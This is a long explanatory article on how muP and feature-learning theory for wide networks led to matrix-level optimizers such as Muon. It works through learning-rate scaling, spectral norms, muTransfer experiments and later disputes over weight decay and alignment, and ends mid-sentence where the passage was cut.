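# From Feature-Learning Theory to the Muon Optimizer: How Work on Wide Networks Reached Large-Scale Training

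## What an optimizer does, and why the size of a step matters

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights or parameters. Training starts with random weights and changes them slightly, many times, until the network does its task well. The optimizer is the rule that uses information about the network's errors to calculate each change, or step. AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, calculates a separate step for every weight, while the newer Muon calculates the step for a whole matrix of weights at once.

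Several of the largest openly released models were trained with Muon. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used a modified version for the trillion-parameter model in *Kimi K2* (2025), and Kimi's July 2026 announcement of the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 lists a further variant. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, adopted Muon for *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and credits it with faster and more stable training. For years before Muon, researchers had been developing a theory of how very wide networks learn, and part of that theory concerns the kind of step Muon takes. Did the theory produce the gain, or did it only come first? The answer matters outside the study of optimizers because some people study how networks learn in order to understand AI systems and make them safe. If that understanding regularly leads to cheaper or stronger training (a capability spillover), then anyone who decides what research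 to fund or publish has a downside to weigh.

### Layers, losses and gradients

Each layer of a network takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a weight matrix, usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the result, and passes it on. The lists passed between layers are called activations. If the matrix has n columns and m rows, the layer has n inputs (its fan-in) and m outputs (its fan-out), and each output is a sum of n terms, each a weight times an input. The number of units in a layer is its width. At a width of 4096, a square matrix holds nearly 17 million weights.

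The loss is a single number that measures how badly the network is doing. Language models get most of their training in a phase called pretraining, in which the model reads text in small pieces called tokens and predicts each token from the ones before it. The loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the token that came next. DeepSeek's larger V4 model, which has 1.6 trillion weights, was trained on 33 trillion tokens.

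The gradient holds, for every weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. For a weight matrix W the gradient G is a matrix of the same shape. To bring the loss down, the optimizer moves against it:

W ← W − η·G

The factor η is the learning rate, and it has to suit the problem. For example, if the loss is ½w² for a single weight w, the gradient is w, so each step multiplies w by 1 − η. With η = 0.1, the weight loses a tenth of its value per step and slowly approaches the minimum at zero. With η = 1, it reaches the minimum in one step. With η = 2.5, each step multiplies w by −1.5, so the weight changes sign and moves further from zero every time.

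Real training is similarly lopsided. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) describes a loss that worsens gradually as the learning rate falls below its best value but rises sharply above it, because training becomes unstable. Setting the rate too high can therefore make the run fail, whereas setting it too low wastes computation.

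### SGD and AdamW

Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, estimates the gradient from a random batch of the data instead of computing it over trillions of tokens. It takes a step, then draws another batch. For example, *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used batches of about half a million tokens, so a run on 100 billion tokens took roughly 190,000 steps.

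Each estimate is noisy, and the usual remedy is momentum: the optimizer steps along a running average m of recent gradients g.

m ← β·m + (1 − β)·g

With β = 0.9, the newest gradient makes up a tenth of the average, and the weight of each older gradient shrinks by a tenth per step. Averaging mostly cancels noise that flips direction between batches and preserves directions that persist across them.

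AdamW keeps that average and adds a second, v, of the squared gradient of each weight. It then divides one by the root of the other. Leaving out some small corrections, and with λ for the strength of the weight decay, the update has the form that *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) gives:

w ← (1 − η·λ)·w − η·m/√v

The division evens out differences in gradient scale. Two weights with steady gradients of 100 and 0.01 both move by about η per step. A weight whose gradient keeps changing sign hardly moves, because m stays near zero while v does not.

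The factor (1 − η·λ) applies weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at every step. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, used λ = 0.1 and tried learning rates between 0.00008 and 0.002. At a learning rate of 0.0003, the decay removes 0.003% of each weight per step. After about 33,000 steps, a weight that received no other updates would shrink to 37% of its starting value.

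The W in AdamW comes from weight decay. The older practice was to add a penalty on large weights to the loss. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, pointed out that this is equivalent to shrinking the weights directly under plain SGD, up to a rescaling, but not under Adam, AdamW's predecessor. Adam divides the penalty's gradient by √v along with the rest of the gradient, so the weights with the largest gradients shrink the least. They took the decay out of the gradient and applied it directly to the weights. The textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) describes AdamW as the default in many of today's deep learning frameworks.

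AdamW computes its step entry by entry, treating a weight matrix as a list of separate numbers. If the entries were shuffled into one long list, updated there, and put back in place, the result would be exactly the same. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (Bernstein and Newhouse, 2024) shows that with both averages switched off, the Adam step reduces to the sign of the gradient, so every weight goes up or down by exactly η, regardless of the other weights' gradients. Bernstein and Newhouse remark that measuring weights as one flat list seems to "throw away" the fact that a network consists of matrices. Whether that is a real loss depends on what structure a matrix has beyond its list of entries.

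### Two ways to measure a matrix

A matrix can stretch some vectors more than others. For example, the matrix A with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) sends (1, 1) to (3, 3), which is three times as long, and leaves (1, −1) unchanged. The two inputs are perpendicular, and so are the two outputs. Every matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions that it sends to perpendicular output directions (or to zero). The stretch factors along these input directions are called its singular values, which for A are 3 and 1.

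The spectral norm is the largest singular value, so ‖A‖ₒₚ = 3. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023) defines it as the largest factor by which a matrix can lengthen a vector. For example, A sends (1, 0), which has length 1, to (2, 1), which has length √5, or about 2.24, so it lengthens this vector by a factor of less than 3.

The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, in this case √(4 + 1 + 1 + 4) = √10, or about 3.16. It also equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, √(9 + 1), so it reflects the stretching in all directions, while the spectral norm measures only the greatest.

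Rearranging the same four entries into a matrix with rows (2, 2) and (1, 1) leaves the Frobenius norm at √10. But the new matrix sends (1, −1) to zero and stretches (1, 1) by a factor of √10, so its singular values are 3.16 and 0, and it maps every input onto a single line. As layers of a network, the two matrices do quite different things.

In a large matrix the gap can be much wider. Suppose a sign step changes every entry of a 4096 × 4096 matrix by η. If all the changes have the same sign, the spectral norm of the step is 4096·η. If the plus and minus signs are arranged so that the rows are perpendicular, it is only 64·η. Both steps change each entry by the same amount, but the first step's largest possible effect on the layer's output is 64 times the second's.

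### What goes wrong in a wider network

Each output of a hidden layer is a sum over n inputs. At the start of training, the weights are random with a typical size of 1/√n, so the terms largely cancel and the output has a size of about 1 at any width. The optimizer's changes, by contrast, all push the output in the direction that lowers the loss, so they tend to add up. Kalra and Barkeshli give this as the reason why a hidden layer's learning rate under AdamW has to be inversely proportional to its width.

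If every weight moves by 0.001 and the inputs have size 1, the output can shift by about 0.26 at width 256 and by 8.2 at width 8192. If the output has size 1, the first shift is a reasonable correction, but the second overwhelms the original value. These figures are upper limits because they assume the weight changes align perfectly with the inputs. Kalra and Barkeshli note that in practice the alignment is low early in training and never becomes complete.

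*Tensor Programs V* (2022), a paper on how to choose such settings for large networks, has an example small enough to follow by hand. The network has one input x, n hidden units and one output. The vector U holds the n weights going in, each of size about 1, and V holds the n weights coming out, each of size about 1/√n. The output is (V·U)x. One step of SGD with learning rate 1 turns V into V + θU and U into U + θV, where θ is some number of ordinary size that depends on the data. Multiplying out, the new output is

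(V·U + θ·U·U + θ·V·V + θ²·U·V)x

The term V·V is about 1. U·U is a sum of n squares, each about 1, so it is about n. With θ = 0.1, the U·U term adds roughly 26 to the factor in front of x in a single step at width 256, and roughly 819 at width 8192.

Dividing the learning rate by n stops the explosion, but it also shrinks the V·V term, which carries the effect of changing U, to θ/n. At width 8192, the input layer contributes about one eight-thousandth as much as the output layer, so it has more or less stopped learning. *Tensor Programs V* reports the same problem in transformers, the architecture behind current language models. In the conventional set-up, the model's output scores explode with width after one step, while the vectors that represent individual words change by an amount that does not depend on width. A learning rate low enough to control the scores leaves the word vectors almost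 unchanged. No single rate suits both, so the paper uses a set of rules called muP, which sets the rate for each kind of layer separately.

The shift also appears in experiments. *Tensor Programs V* trained networks with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, at widths from 256 to 8192. The best learning rate changed by about a factor of ten over that range. The best rate for the narrowest network gave very bad results on the widest or made its training diverge. On a German-to-English translation task, settings tuned on a model a quarter as wide also made training diverge when the researchers copied them to the full model.

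### The price of tuning at full size

The best learning rate depends on how much data the run will use as well as on the model's width. Zhou and colleagues fitted a formula to many AdamW runs in which the best rate is proportional to the model size to the power −0.22 times the number of training tokens to the power −0.35. By that formula, making the model ten times as large lowers the best rate to about 60% of its previous value, and using ten times the data lowers it to about 45%.

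The safe way to find a good learning rate is to try several on a model of the full size to be trained. Zaiwen Yang and colleagues did this for models of up to 707 million weights, trying ten rates, each double the one before. A common rule of thumb, which they also use, is to estimate the number of arithmetic operations in a run as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. By this rule, their largest run took about 4 × 10²⁰ operations. The same rule gives about 10²⁵ for DeepSeek's larger V4 model, more than twenty thousand times as many, counting only the 49 billion weights that are active for any one token.

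Runs of that size are too expensive to repeat just to tune one setting. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that the cost of the most compute-intensive runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. A chart by Dror Poleg, based on estimates by the research group Epoch AI, puts the most expensive run as of July 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the figure for GPT-4 in 2023. Time is also a constraint, since the main phase of a large run often lasts weeks or months, according to Zhou and colleagues.

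So developers tune on smaller or shorter runs and extrapolate, and errors in the extrapolation cost them money. In one test, Zaiwen Yang and colleagues predicted the learning rate for their 707-million-weight model on 100 billion tokens from short runs that used 13% of the computation. The prediction was too low. The final loss was less than 0.007 worse, but they estimated that the model would have needed 17% more computation to make up this small difference. When they used the same short runs to fit the size of the step relative to the size of the weights, the extra computation fell to 1.2%. These percentages may not carry over to the largest models. If they did, the poorer forecast would add $34 million to a $200 million run.

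## Feature learning in very wide networks and the muP scaling rule

The muP rules grew out of research on networks of infinite width. Nobody can build such a network, but it is easier to analyse than a real one because each output of a layer is a sum over so many units that the randomness of the initial weights averages out. The share of heads in a million coin tosses is easier to predict than the share in ten for much the same reason. If a network's behaviour converges as its width grows, the limit also approximately describes large finite networks. There are several possible limits, and the one a network approaches depends on how its initial weights and learning rates change with width.

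### Features that stay put and features that move

In a network with one hidden layer of n units, each unit computes an activation from the input. The output is the sum of the n activations, each multiplied by an output weight. The activations are the network's features, its internal description of the input.

Suppose the output weights in a network of width n are about 1/√n in size. The gradient that reaches a unit is proportional to its output weight, so a step with learning rate 1 changes each activation by about 1/√n, or 0.01 at width 10,000. The change in the output doesn't shrink with width, because the n small changes add up: n · (1/√n) · (1/√n) = 1. As n grows, the network still learns its task, but each feature stays closer to its random starting value.

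If the output weights are about 1/n and the learning rate is raised to n, each activation moves by n · (1/n) = 1, and the output moves by n · 1 · (1/n) = 1. The features therefore change as much at width 10,000 as at width 100.

Researchers call the case with frozen features the kernel regime. In the limit, a training step on an example ξ′ changes the output f for any input ξ according to

f(ξ) ← f(ξ) − η · K(ξ, ξ′) · L′

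Here L′ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output on ξ′, and the kernel K is a number that measures how similarly the network treats the two inputs. The best-known example is the neural tangent kernel. Training never alters K, so the similarity between two inputs stays exactly what it was when the weights were random.

*Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2020) showed that this is a serious handicap. It proved that in the kernel limit, pretraining a network and then adapting it to a new task with a new final layer works no better than starting from random weights. Pretraining does work for real language models, so the kernel limit describes them poorly. The paper also computed both kinds of limit exactly for Word2Vec, an early method of learning a vector for each word from text. The vectors for American cities and states were essentially random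 in the kernel limit, but formed separate groups in the feature-learning limit. The infinitely wide feature-learning network also did better on word analogies than the finite networks, whose scores rose toward its score as their width increased.

### The Dynamical Dichotomy

Yang and Hu then classified a family of scalings in which each layer's weights are trainable values multiplied by n^(−a). The trainable values start random with size n^(−b), and the learning rate is a constant times n^(−c). The exponents a and b can differ from layer to layer. The family includes the usual set-up in deep learning software and both of the scalings above.

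Some members are useless, either because the learning rate is too large for the width and the activations or outputs grow without bound, or because it is too small and the network's function never changes. For each remaining member, training changes the last hidden layer's features by about n^(−r), where r is a simple function of the exponents. If r = 0, the network learns features in the limit. If r is greater than 0, its output follows the kernel equation exactly. Yang and Hu call this theorem the Dynamical Dichotomy. It covers all the remaining members, so none of them shows mildly nonlinear behaviour between these two cases.

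Standard parametrization, the usual set-up with one learning rate for all layers, is in the kernel regime in the infinite-width limit. If the SGD learning rate falls more slowly than 1/n, the outputs diverge after a single step. If it falls like 1/n, then r = 1/2 and the features stay fixed during training. Yang and Hu point out that finite networks in the standard set-up do learn features.

Even among scalings with r = 0, some layers may contribute nothing in the limit. Yang and Hu therefore looked for a scaling in which every weight matrix changes as much as it can without causing anything to diverge. They proved that the maximal update parametrization (muP) is the only member of the family that does this while also making the initial output weights as large as stability allows, up to rescalings that leave training unchanged.

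The proof covers only fully connected networks with certain smooth nonlinearities, trained by SGD, and it holds the number of training steps fixed while the width goes to infinity. Large language models, by contrast, have widths in the thousands and often train for hundreds of thousands of steps. *Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) extended the classification to adaptive optimizers such as Adam. The series is named after its proof technique, which is to write the entire training run as a sequence of matrix multiplications and entry-by-entry functions, then work out the distribution of the activations one operation at a time.

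### The rules for each layer

The table gives the rules as *Tensor Programs V* states them. Each entry shows only how a setting scales with the layer's dimensions, and the developer still has to tune the constant that multiplies it. A 1 means the setting does not depend on width.

| Layer | Initial variance, standard | Initial variance, muP | SGD rate, standard | SGD rate, muP | Adam rate, standard | Adam rate, muP |
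|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1/fan-in | 1/fan-in | 1 | fan-out | 1 | 1 |
| Hidden | 1/fan-in | 1/fan-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/fan-in |
| Output | 1/fan-in | 1/fan-in² | 1 | 1/fan-in | 1 | 1/fan-in |

Most of the entries follow from the contrast described earlier. The contributions of random initial weights largely cancel, so their sum grows only like √n, but training changes the weights in ways that are correlated with the inputs, so the contributions of those changes add up to a sum that grows like n. Hidden weights can therefore start at size 1/√n (a variance of 1/n), but Adam's learning rate for them has to fall like 1/n. Under SGD, the hidden learning rate can stay constant because, with muP's small output weights, the gradient entries already shrink like 1/n.

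An input layer receives a fixed number of inputs, such as the pixels of an image, however wide the network is. It doesn't sum over the width, so Adam's learning rate for it can stay constant. The output layer sums over the width, and during training the hidden features become correlated even with its initial weights, so those weights must start at a size of 1/n instead of 1/√n. Transformers also need a change to their attention mechanism, which compares tokens by multiplying two vectors of length d entry by entry and adding up the products. Standard practice divides the sum by √d, while muP divides it by d because training also makes these two vectors correlated.

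The small network from the previous section, with output (V·U)x, shows the effect. Under muP the entries of V start at about 1/n, the learning rate is 1/n for V and n for U, and after one step the factor in front of x is

V·U + (θ/n)·U·U + θn·V·V + θ²·U·V

U·U is about n and V·V is about 1/n, so the two middle terms are each about θ, and both layers now contribute equally. With θ = 0.1, the two terms add 0.2 in total at both width 256 and width 8192.

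In practice, a developer picks a base width and scales settings only by the ratio of the new width to the base. If the best Adam learning rate at width 256 is 0.006, then at width 4096 the hidden and output matrices get a sixteenth of that, 0.000375, and the table of word vectors keeps 0.006. Mistakes are easy to make, so *Tensor Programs V* recommends training networks of several widths for a few steps and plotting how much each layer's activations change. If a curve rises or falls steadily with width, the code has an error.

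### Tuning a small model to train a large one

Yang and Hu had been studying what wide networks can learn. *Tensor Programs V* turned muP into a money-saving method called muTransfer, in which practitioners tune the settings on a small proxy model under muP and then copy them to the full-sized model.

The choice of variables matters even in a toy problem, such as choosing a multiplier c that gives a sum of n random numbers a certain typical size. The best c falls like 1/√n, so a value tuned for n = 100 is ten times too large for n = 10,000. But the best value of α = c·√n is nearly the same for both, so α can be tuned on the small problem. The muP rules provide the corresponding scaling factors for a network's learning rates and initial weights. In the CIFAR-10 image experiments, the best learning rate under standard parametrization had moved by a factor of ten, but under muP the best rate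 at width 128 was also the best at width 8192.

The German-to-English translation experiment compared muTransfer with direct tuning, using the same amount of computation for each. That was enough to try 64 combinations of settings on a proxy a quarter as wide as the full model, or 5 on the full model itself. The researchers repeated each search 25 times. The median score on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, was 35.33 with muTransfer and 35.00 with direct tuning. The difference was larger at the 25th percentile, where the scores were 35.27 and 33.62. For BERT-large, a language model with 350 million weights, they tried 256 combinations on a 13-million-weight proxy, using about as much computation in total as one full BERT-large training run. The resulting BERT-large had a test loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for an existing, well-tuned version.

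The largest test used a model of the GPT-3 family, OpenAI's language models of 2020. The target had 6.7 billion weights and a width of 4096, and the proxy had 40 million weights and a width of 256. The researchers ran the proxy 467 times with random settings, 350 times on 4 billion tokens and 117 times on 16 billion. They then trained the target once, on 300 billion tokens. With computation again estimated from weights times tokens, the cost of tuning relative to the final run was

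40 million × (350 × 4 billion + 117 × 16 billion) / (6.7 billion × 300 billion) ≈ 0.065

which the paper gives as 7%. The tuned model reached a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a new run with GPT-3's original settings. On HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible ending for a passage, it scored 72.0% without examples. The published GPT-3 models scored 67.4% at the same size and 70.9% at 13 billion weights. Across the whole set of tests it was about level with the 13-billion model.

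It is unclear how much of that gain came from muP, because the two runs differed in other ways, as the paper acknowledges. The comparison run mistakenly used an older way of encoding token positions. The muP run kept diverging in 16-bit arithmetic, so the researchers switched it to the more precise 32-bit format, but they lacked the resources to repeat the comparison run that way. The two runs also lowered the learning rate on different schedules. The experiment shows that settings from a model 168 times smaller worked well at full size, but not that muP alone made a 6.7-billion-parameter model as good as a 13-billion-parameter one.

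Settings that mainly prevent overfitting, such as weight decay, did not transfer well, because their best values depend on the quantity of data as well as the size of the model. Transfer across depth had no theory behind it and worked for only one of the two common transformer designs.

*Tensor Programs V* does not explain why the best learning rate settles at a much smaller width than the loss does, which is what makes transfer useful. At a large enough width, the best learning rate must stop changing, because everything about the network has stopped changing. But the loss would have stopped improving too, so there would be no reason to train the larger model. *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) derives that if transfer is possible with muP and feature learning is an advantage, then only muP should allow transfer. The paper adds that it is still hard to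 work out when those conditions hold. According to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026), Hayou gave the first formal proof of transfer across widths, for linear networks, which have no nonlinear functions between their layers. Developers therefore adopted muTransfer because it worked in experiments, with a theory that made it plausible but did not guarantee it.

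### Who uses muP

Several developers have published how they used muP. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023), from the chip company Cerebras, reports testing 200 random combinations of settings on a 40-million-weight proxy and applying the results to models of 111 million to 2.7 billion weights. *YuLan-Mini* (2024) describes a similar procedure with a 50-million-weight proxy. Its developers turned to muP after settings from the proxy had left the larger model unstable, and they cite Cerebras-GPT and MiniCPM, another small language model, as typical users. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) adds two more models whose published recipes used some variant of muP, Falcon-H1 and Cohere's Command A.

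There are only hints about whether the best-known commercial models used muP, and Kosson and colleagues collect these too. Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4. The configuration files of xAI's Grok-2 suggest that it used muP. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 cites *Tensor Programs V*, some of whose authors worked at OpenAI. The citation shows that the GPT-4 team knew of the method, but not that they used it. The public record therefore supports the claim that muP reached real products, mostly small and medium-sized ones, but its role in the largest American models remains unclear.

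### Learning rates that ought to be too large

Many developers still use standard parametrization, and their models learn features well at learning rates that the theory rules out. In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025) measured this mismatch in fully connected networks up to width 16,384 and GPT-style models up to 1.4 billion weights. The best learning rate often fell roughly as 1/√n, where n is the width, whereas the theory had predicted that the largest stable rate would fall as 1/n. Going from width 256 to 4,096, that means dividing the rate by 4 instead of 16.

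Haas and colleagues traced the gap to the loss function. Yang and Hu had counted a scaling as unstable if the network's outputs grow without bound. Language models, however, convert their output scores into probabilities before computing the loss, and the training signal sent back through the network is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. No entry of that difference can exceed 1 in size, however large the scores become. With a squared-error loss, the signal is the difference between the raw output and the target, so an exploding output produces an exploding gradient. Haas and colleagues proved that with the probability-based loss and SGD, there is a range of learning rates between 1/n and 1/√n where the output scores diverge while the hidden activations and gradients stay stable. At the upper edge of this range, the hidden layers learn features even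 at infinite width. In their experiments with squared error, the old limit of 1/n held.

The new results come from the same kind of width calculation with one assumption relaxed, so they repair the theory more than they refute it. They remove one argument for muP, which was that standard parametrization must either blow up or learn no features. But at the 1/√n rate, the input layer still stops learning as the width grows, and the growing scores can distort the best learning rate. Haas and colleagues therefore still recommend muP's learning rates.

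Kalra and Barkeshli listed four differences between muP and a standard set-up whose single AdamW learning rate falls like 1/n: the learning rate for the word vectors, the learning rate for the normalization layers, the initial size of the output weights, and the scaling of attention. They tested all 16 combinations. Raising the rate for the word vectors to muP's value was enough to make standard parametrization transfer about as well as muP, and lowering it in muP brought the instabilities back. On this evidence, most of muP's benefit under AdamW comes from one entry in the table, the learning rate for the word vectors. The theory got this entry right because, as explained above, looking up a word vector involves no sum over the width.

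Zhou and colleagues, however, found that muTransfer did worse than their own fitted formula for the best learning rate on mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only part of the weights. At both 4 billion and 12 billion total weights, after training on 500 billion tokens, the model with the fitted rate did clearly better on multiple-choice exams in English and Chinese. They also searched for separate learning rates for the word vectors, the hidden layers and two other parts of the model, and found almost no gain over one global rate, which seems to contradict Kalra and Barkeshli.

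The models' widths may explain some of the disagreement. The proxy for muTransfer had 2 billion weights, and doubling the number of weights by widening a model makes it only about 1.4 times as wide. The muP rules change very little over so small a range, and a single well-tuned learning rate can suit every layer. The muTransfer run also relied on additional rules to go from 200 billion tokens to 500 billion, so the poor result may reflect those rules as much as muP itself. The comparison does show that a developer who can do test runs at several fairly large sizes may do better with a fitted curve than with muTransfer.

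### Is weight decay doing the work?

Kosson and colleagues attack muP at its foundation, the assumption that weight changes are strongly aligned with a layer's inputs while the weights themselves are not. They look at relative changes. When an update ΔW alters a layer's output Y = WX by ΔY, then

‖ΔY‖/‖Y‖ = (alignment ratio) × ‖ΔW‖/‖W‖

where the norms are Frobenius norms and the alignment ratio measures how much more effectively the update acts on the inputs than the existing weights do, for their size. Under muP's assumptions the ratio grows like √n. A model 16 times as wide would then need relative weight updates a quarter as large to change its features at the same pace.

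In training runs with LLaMA-type language models, the ratio did start out that way, but it quickly fell to about 1 at every width measured, partly because the batches were large. Each token pushes the weights in a direction aligned with its own activations, but the pushes from all the other tokens interfere with it. With about a million tokens in a batch and a width of at most 6,144, the interference is larger than the token's own effect. Once the ratio is 1 for narrow and wide models alike, both need the same relative update size, so muP makes the wide model's updates too small.

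Learning rates nevertheless transfer under muP, and Kosson and colleagues attribute this to weight decay. AdamW multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at every step. Eventually this shrinkage balances the growth from new updates, after which the relative update size is proportional to √(ηλ). If muP divides η by 16 and λ stays the same, the relative updates end up a quarter as large, as muP prescribes. But several research groups had found that transfer works well only with "independent" weight decay, which also multiplies λ by 16, and Kosson and colleagues reproduced this finding on a model with a billion weights trained on 20 billion tokens. Independent weight decay leaves ηλ, and therefore the eventual size of the relative updates, unchanged, so it cancels muP's scaling later in training.

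On this account, the only remaining effect of muP's scaling is a gentler start, in which the wide model begins with much smaller relative updates that then grow to match those of the narrow one. Training schedules usually include a warmup already, with a learning rate that rises over the first steps. When the researchers dropped muP's scaling and used a standard linear warmup, transfer was poor, even if the warmup took up half the run. Transfer was good when they added an exponential warmup, although muP with independent weight decay remained slightly more stable at high learning rates. The researchers call muP with independent weight decay a perfectly valid and practical choice, and object only to the explanation of why it works.

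Other measurements of alignment differ. Haas and colleagues found that alignment depended little on width even after about 2,000 batches, much as the infinite-width theory predicts. They were responding to an earlier study, not to Kosson and colleagues, and they measured the total change in the weights since the start of training, relative to its spectral norm (adjusted for the layer's dimensions). They argue that norms based on the average size of the entries can mislead here, because the accumulated change spreads over more directions as training continues, which raises its Frobenius norm even if its effect on the actual inputs stays the same. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) reports alignment midway between none and full for a transformer variant, and obtains its best transfer with a hidden learning rate proportional to n^(−3/4). For a model 16 times as wide,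 this divides the rate by 8, rather than by 16 as in muP.

The dispute is partly about AdamW, which controls the size of each weight's change but not how the changes combine. Kosson and colleagues suggest that an optimizer that works on whole matrices, such as Muon, could avoid much of the difficulty by keeping the alignment of its updates constant. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) had already used muP to set the learning rate for a language model trained with Muon.

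## The spectral condition for feature learning

The muP table gives different rules for input, hidden and output layers, and for SGD and Adam, but none for an optimizer that works on whole matrices. In *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, Yang and colleagues derived muP's rules from one requirement on the spectral norm of each weight matrix and of each update to it. Most of their argument is short enough to work through by hand.

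### What the condition requires

Take a layer with n inputs and m outputs, whose weight matrix W turns the input vector h into z = Wh. Yang and colleagues begin with the activations they want:

‖z‖ ~ √m and ‖Δz‖ ~ √m

Here ‖z‖ is the ordinary length of z, Δz is its change after one training step, and ~ means "equal up to a factor that stays within fixed bounds as the width grows". A vector of m entries of size 1 has length √m, so a typical activation should have size about 1 and change by about 1 per step. Because ~ allows constant factors, a change of 0.05 per step at every width satisfies the condition, but a change that halves each time the width quadruples does not.

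The paper takes this as its definition of feature learning. In a footnote, it acknowledges that other researchers use the term in a richer sense, to mean that hidden units learn interpretable functions, and argues that activations have to change for features to be learned in any other sense. But activations that moved by the right amount in a useless direction would also satisfy the definition, so satisfying it doesn't show what a network has learned.

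The spectral condition is

‖W‖ₒₚ ~ √(m/n) and ‖ΔW‖ₒₚ ~ √(m/n)

where ΔW is the change in W after one step. For a square matrix, both norms should be of order 1 at every width. The factor √(m/n) is there because the layer receives a vector of length √n and has to produce one of length √m.

### From the condition to the activations

The simplest case is a network without nonlinear functions, after one step of SGD on one example. Suppose a layer's input has the right length, √n. W can lengthen a vector by at most its spectral norm, so

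‖Wh‖ ≤ ‖W‖ₒₚ · ‖h‖ ~ √(m/n) · √n = √m

and the output is no longer than it should be. After the step, the earlier layers have changed the input by Δh, and multiplying out (W + ΔW)(h + Δh) gives

Δz = ΔW·h + W·Δh + ΔW·Δh

The same bound applies to each of the three terms, so Δz is at most of order √m.

So far we have only shown that the activations don't become too large. A matrix with a large spectral norm can still shrink a particular input to almost nothing, like the earlier matrix that sent (1, −1) to zero. Showing that the activations are also large enough requires alignment, which means that inputs point in directions the matrix stretches strongly. Yang and colleagues justify alignment separately for W and for ΔW.

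The initial weight matrix of a layer with n inputs and m outputs is random. If its entries have size s, it lengthens any given vector by a factor of about s√m, and its spectral norm, the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector, is about s(√m + √n). The first factor is therefore at least about half the second when the layer has at least as many outputs as inputs. The final layer usually has fewer outputs than inputs, but the requirement on activations applies only to the hidden layers.

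For the update, write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output z. The gradient for W is then

G = g·hᵀ

which means that the entry in row i and column j is gᵢ·hⱼ. Every row is a multiple of h, so the matrix has only one non-zero singular value (it has rank one). The SGD step −ηG sends every vector perpendicular to h to zero, and for h itself

‖ΔW·h‖ = η·‖g‖·‖h‖² = ‖ΔW‖ₒₚ·‖h‖

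This equality is exact because the input that produced the gradient is also the direction that the step stretches most. The first term of Δz therefore has length of order √m, and so does Δz, unless the other two terms happen to cancel the first. Since z is the next layer's input, the same argument applies to each later layer.

### Larger batches and later steps

With a batch of B examples, the SGD step is an average of B rank-one matrices. Each input is perfectly aligned with its own example's matrix, which the averaging divides by B. Yang and colleagues also assume that the other examples don't cancel this matrix's contribution and that B stays fixed as the width grows. Because B is fixed, dividing by it doesn't change how anything scales with width.

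They also checked a small network of width 300 on CIFAR-10 images, measuring the stable rank of its updates. Stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm, so it is 1 for a rank-one matrix and at most 300 for a matrix of this size. The updates had a stable rank below 10 even for large batches, and their alignment with the inputs hardly fell.

The assumption of a fixed batch size is weak for language models, because interference from the other tokens in the batch can outweigh a token's own effect. Kosson and colleagues estimated this interference under SGD for unrelated examples. Each other token's effect is about √n times smaller than the token's own, but there are B of them with random signs, so their combined effect is about √(B/n) times the token's own. At the largest width in their experiments, this ratio is about 13. Real gradients are more alike than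 the estimate assumes, especially early in training, which keeps the alignment higher for a while.

Measurements of alignment conflict, as the previous section described. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024), the study to which Haas and colleagues were responding, found many settings in which the usual alignment assumptions would have excluded the best-performing learning-rate exponents. The upper bounds hold either way because they don't rely on alignment. A step that meets the condition can't change the activations by more than intended, but it could change them by less, and the shortfall could depend on width.

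For later steps, the argument also assumes that updates don't cancel the existing weights. Then W + ΔW still has a norm of the right order, and the argument for the first step applies again. It also holds with nonlinear functions, as long as they roughly preserve the size of the activations. However, the argument covers a fixed number of steps, and small steps can accumulate. If 10,000 steps of spectral norm 0.001 all pointed the same way, they would add 10 to the norm of a matrix that started near 1.

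Yang and colleagues tested the theory on long runs by training three-layer networks on 200 images of aeroplanes and cars for 10,000 steps, at widths n from 16 to 4,096. Under muP, the relative change in the features was roughly the same at every width. Under a kernel-regime scaling, it fell like 1/√n, as predicted. The theory did not strictly apply, because the number of steps exceeded the width in every run, and they report being surprised at how well it fitted. However, the task is very small, so the result is weak evidence about a language model trained on trillions of tokens.

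Zhao (2026), in *Towards a Principled Muon under μP*, argues that muP gives the right norms across widths but doesn't guarantee them throughout training. Zhao proposes a variant of Muon that removes the part of each step that acts along the direction in which W stretches most. If the steps are small enough, this keeps the spectral norm of W at its initial value. How small they must be depends on the gap between W's two largest singular values, which can vanish in very large matrices, so Zhao recommends the plain version only for widths up to about 4,096. The optimizer in *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (2026) instead rescales the weights to a spectral norm of √(m/n) during training. Zhao objects that repeated rescaling takes a lot of computation and can also shrink or enlarge the step just taken.

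### Why entry size and the Frobenius norm mislead

Consider a square hidden matrix whose width grows from 1,024 to 4,096 while its entries keep the same typical size s. Its spectral norm depends on how the entries are arranged:

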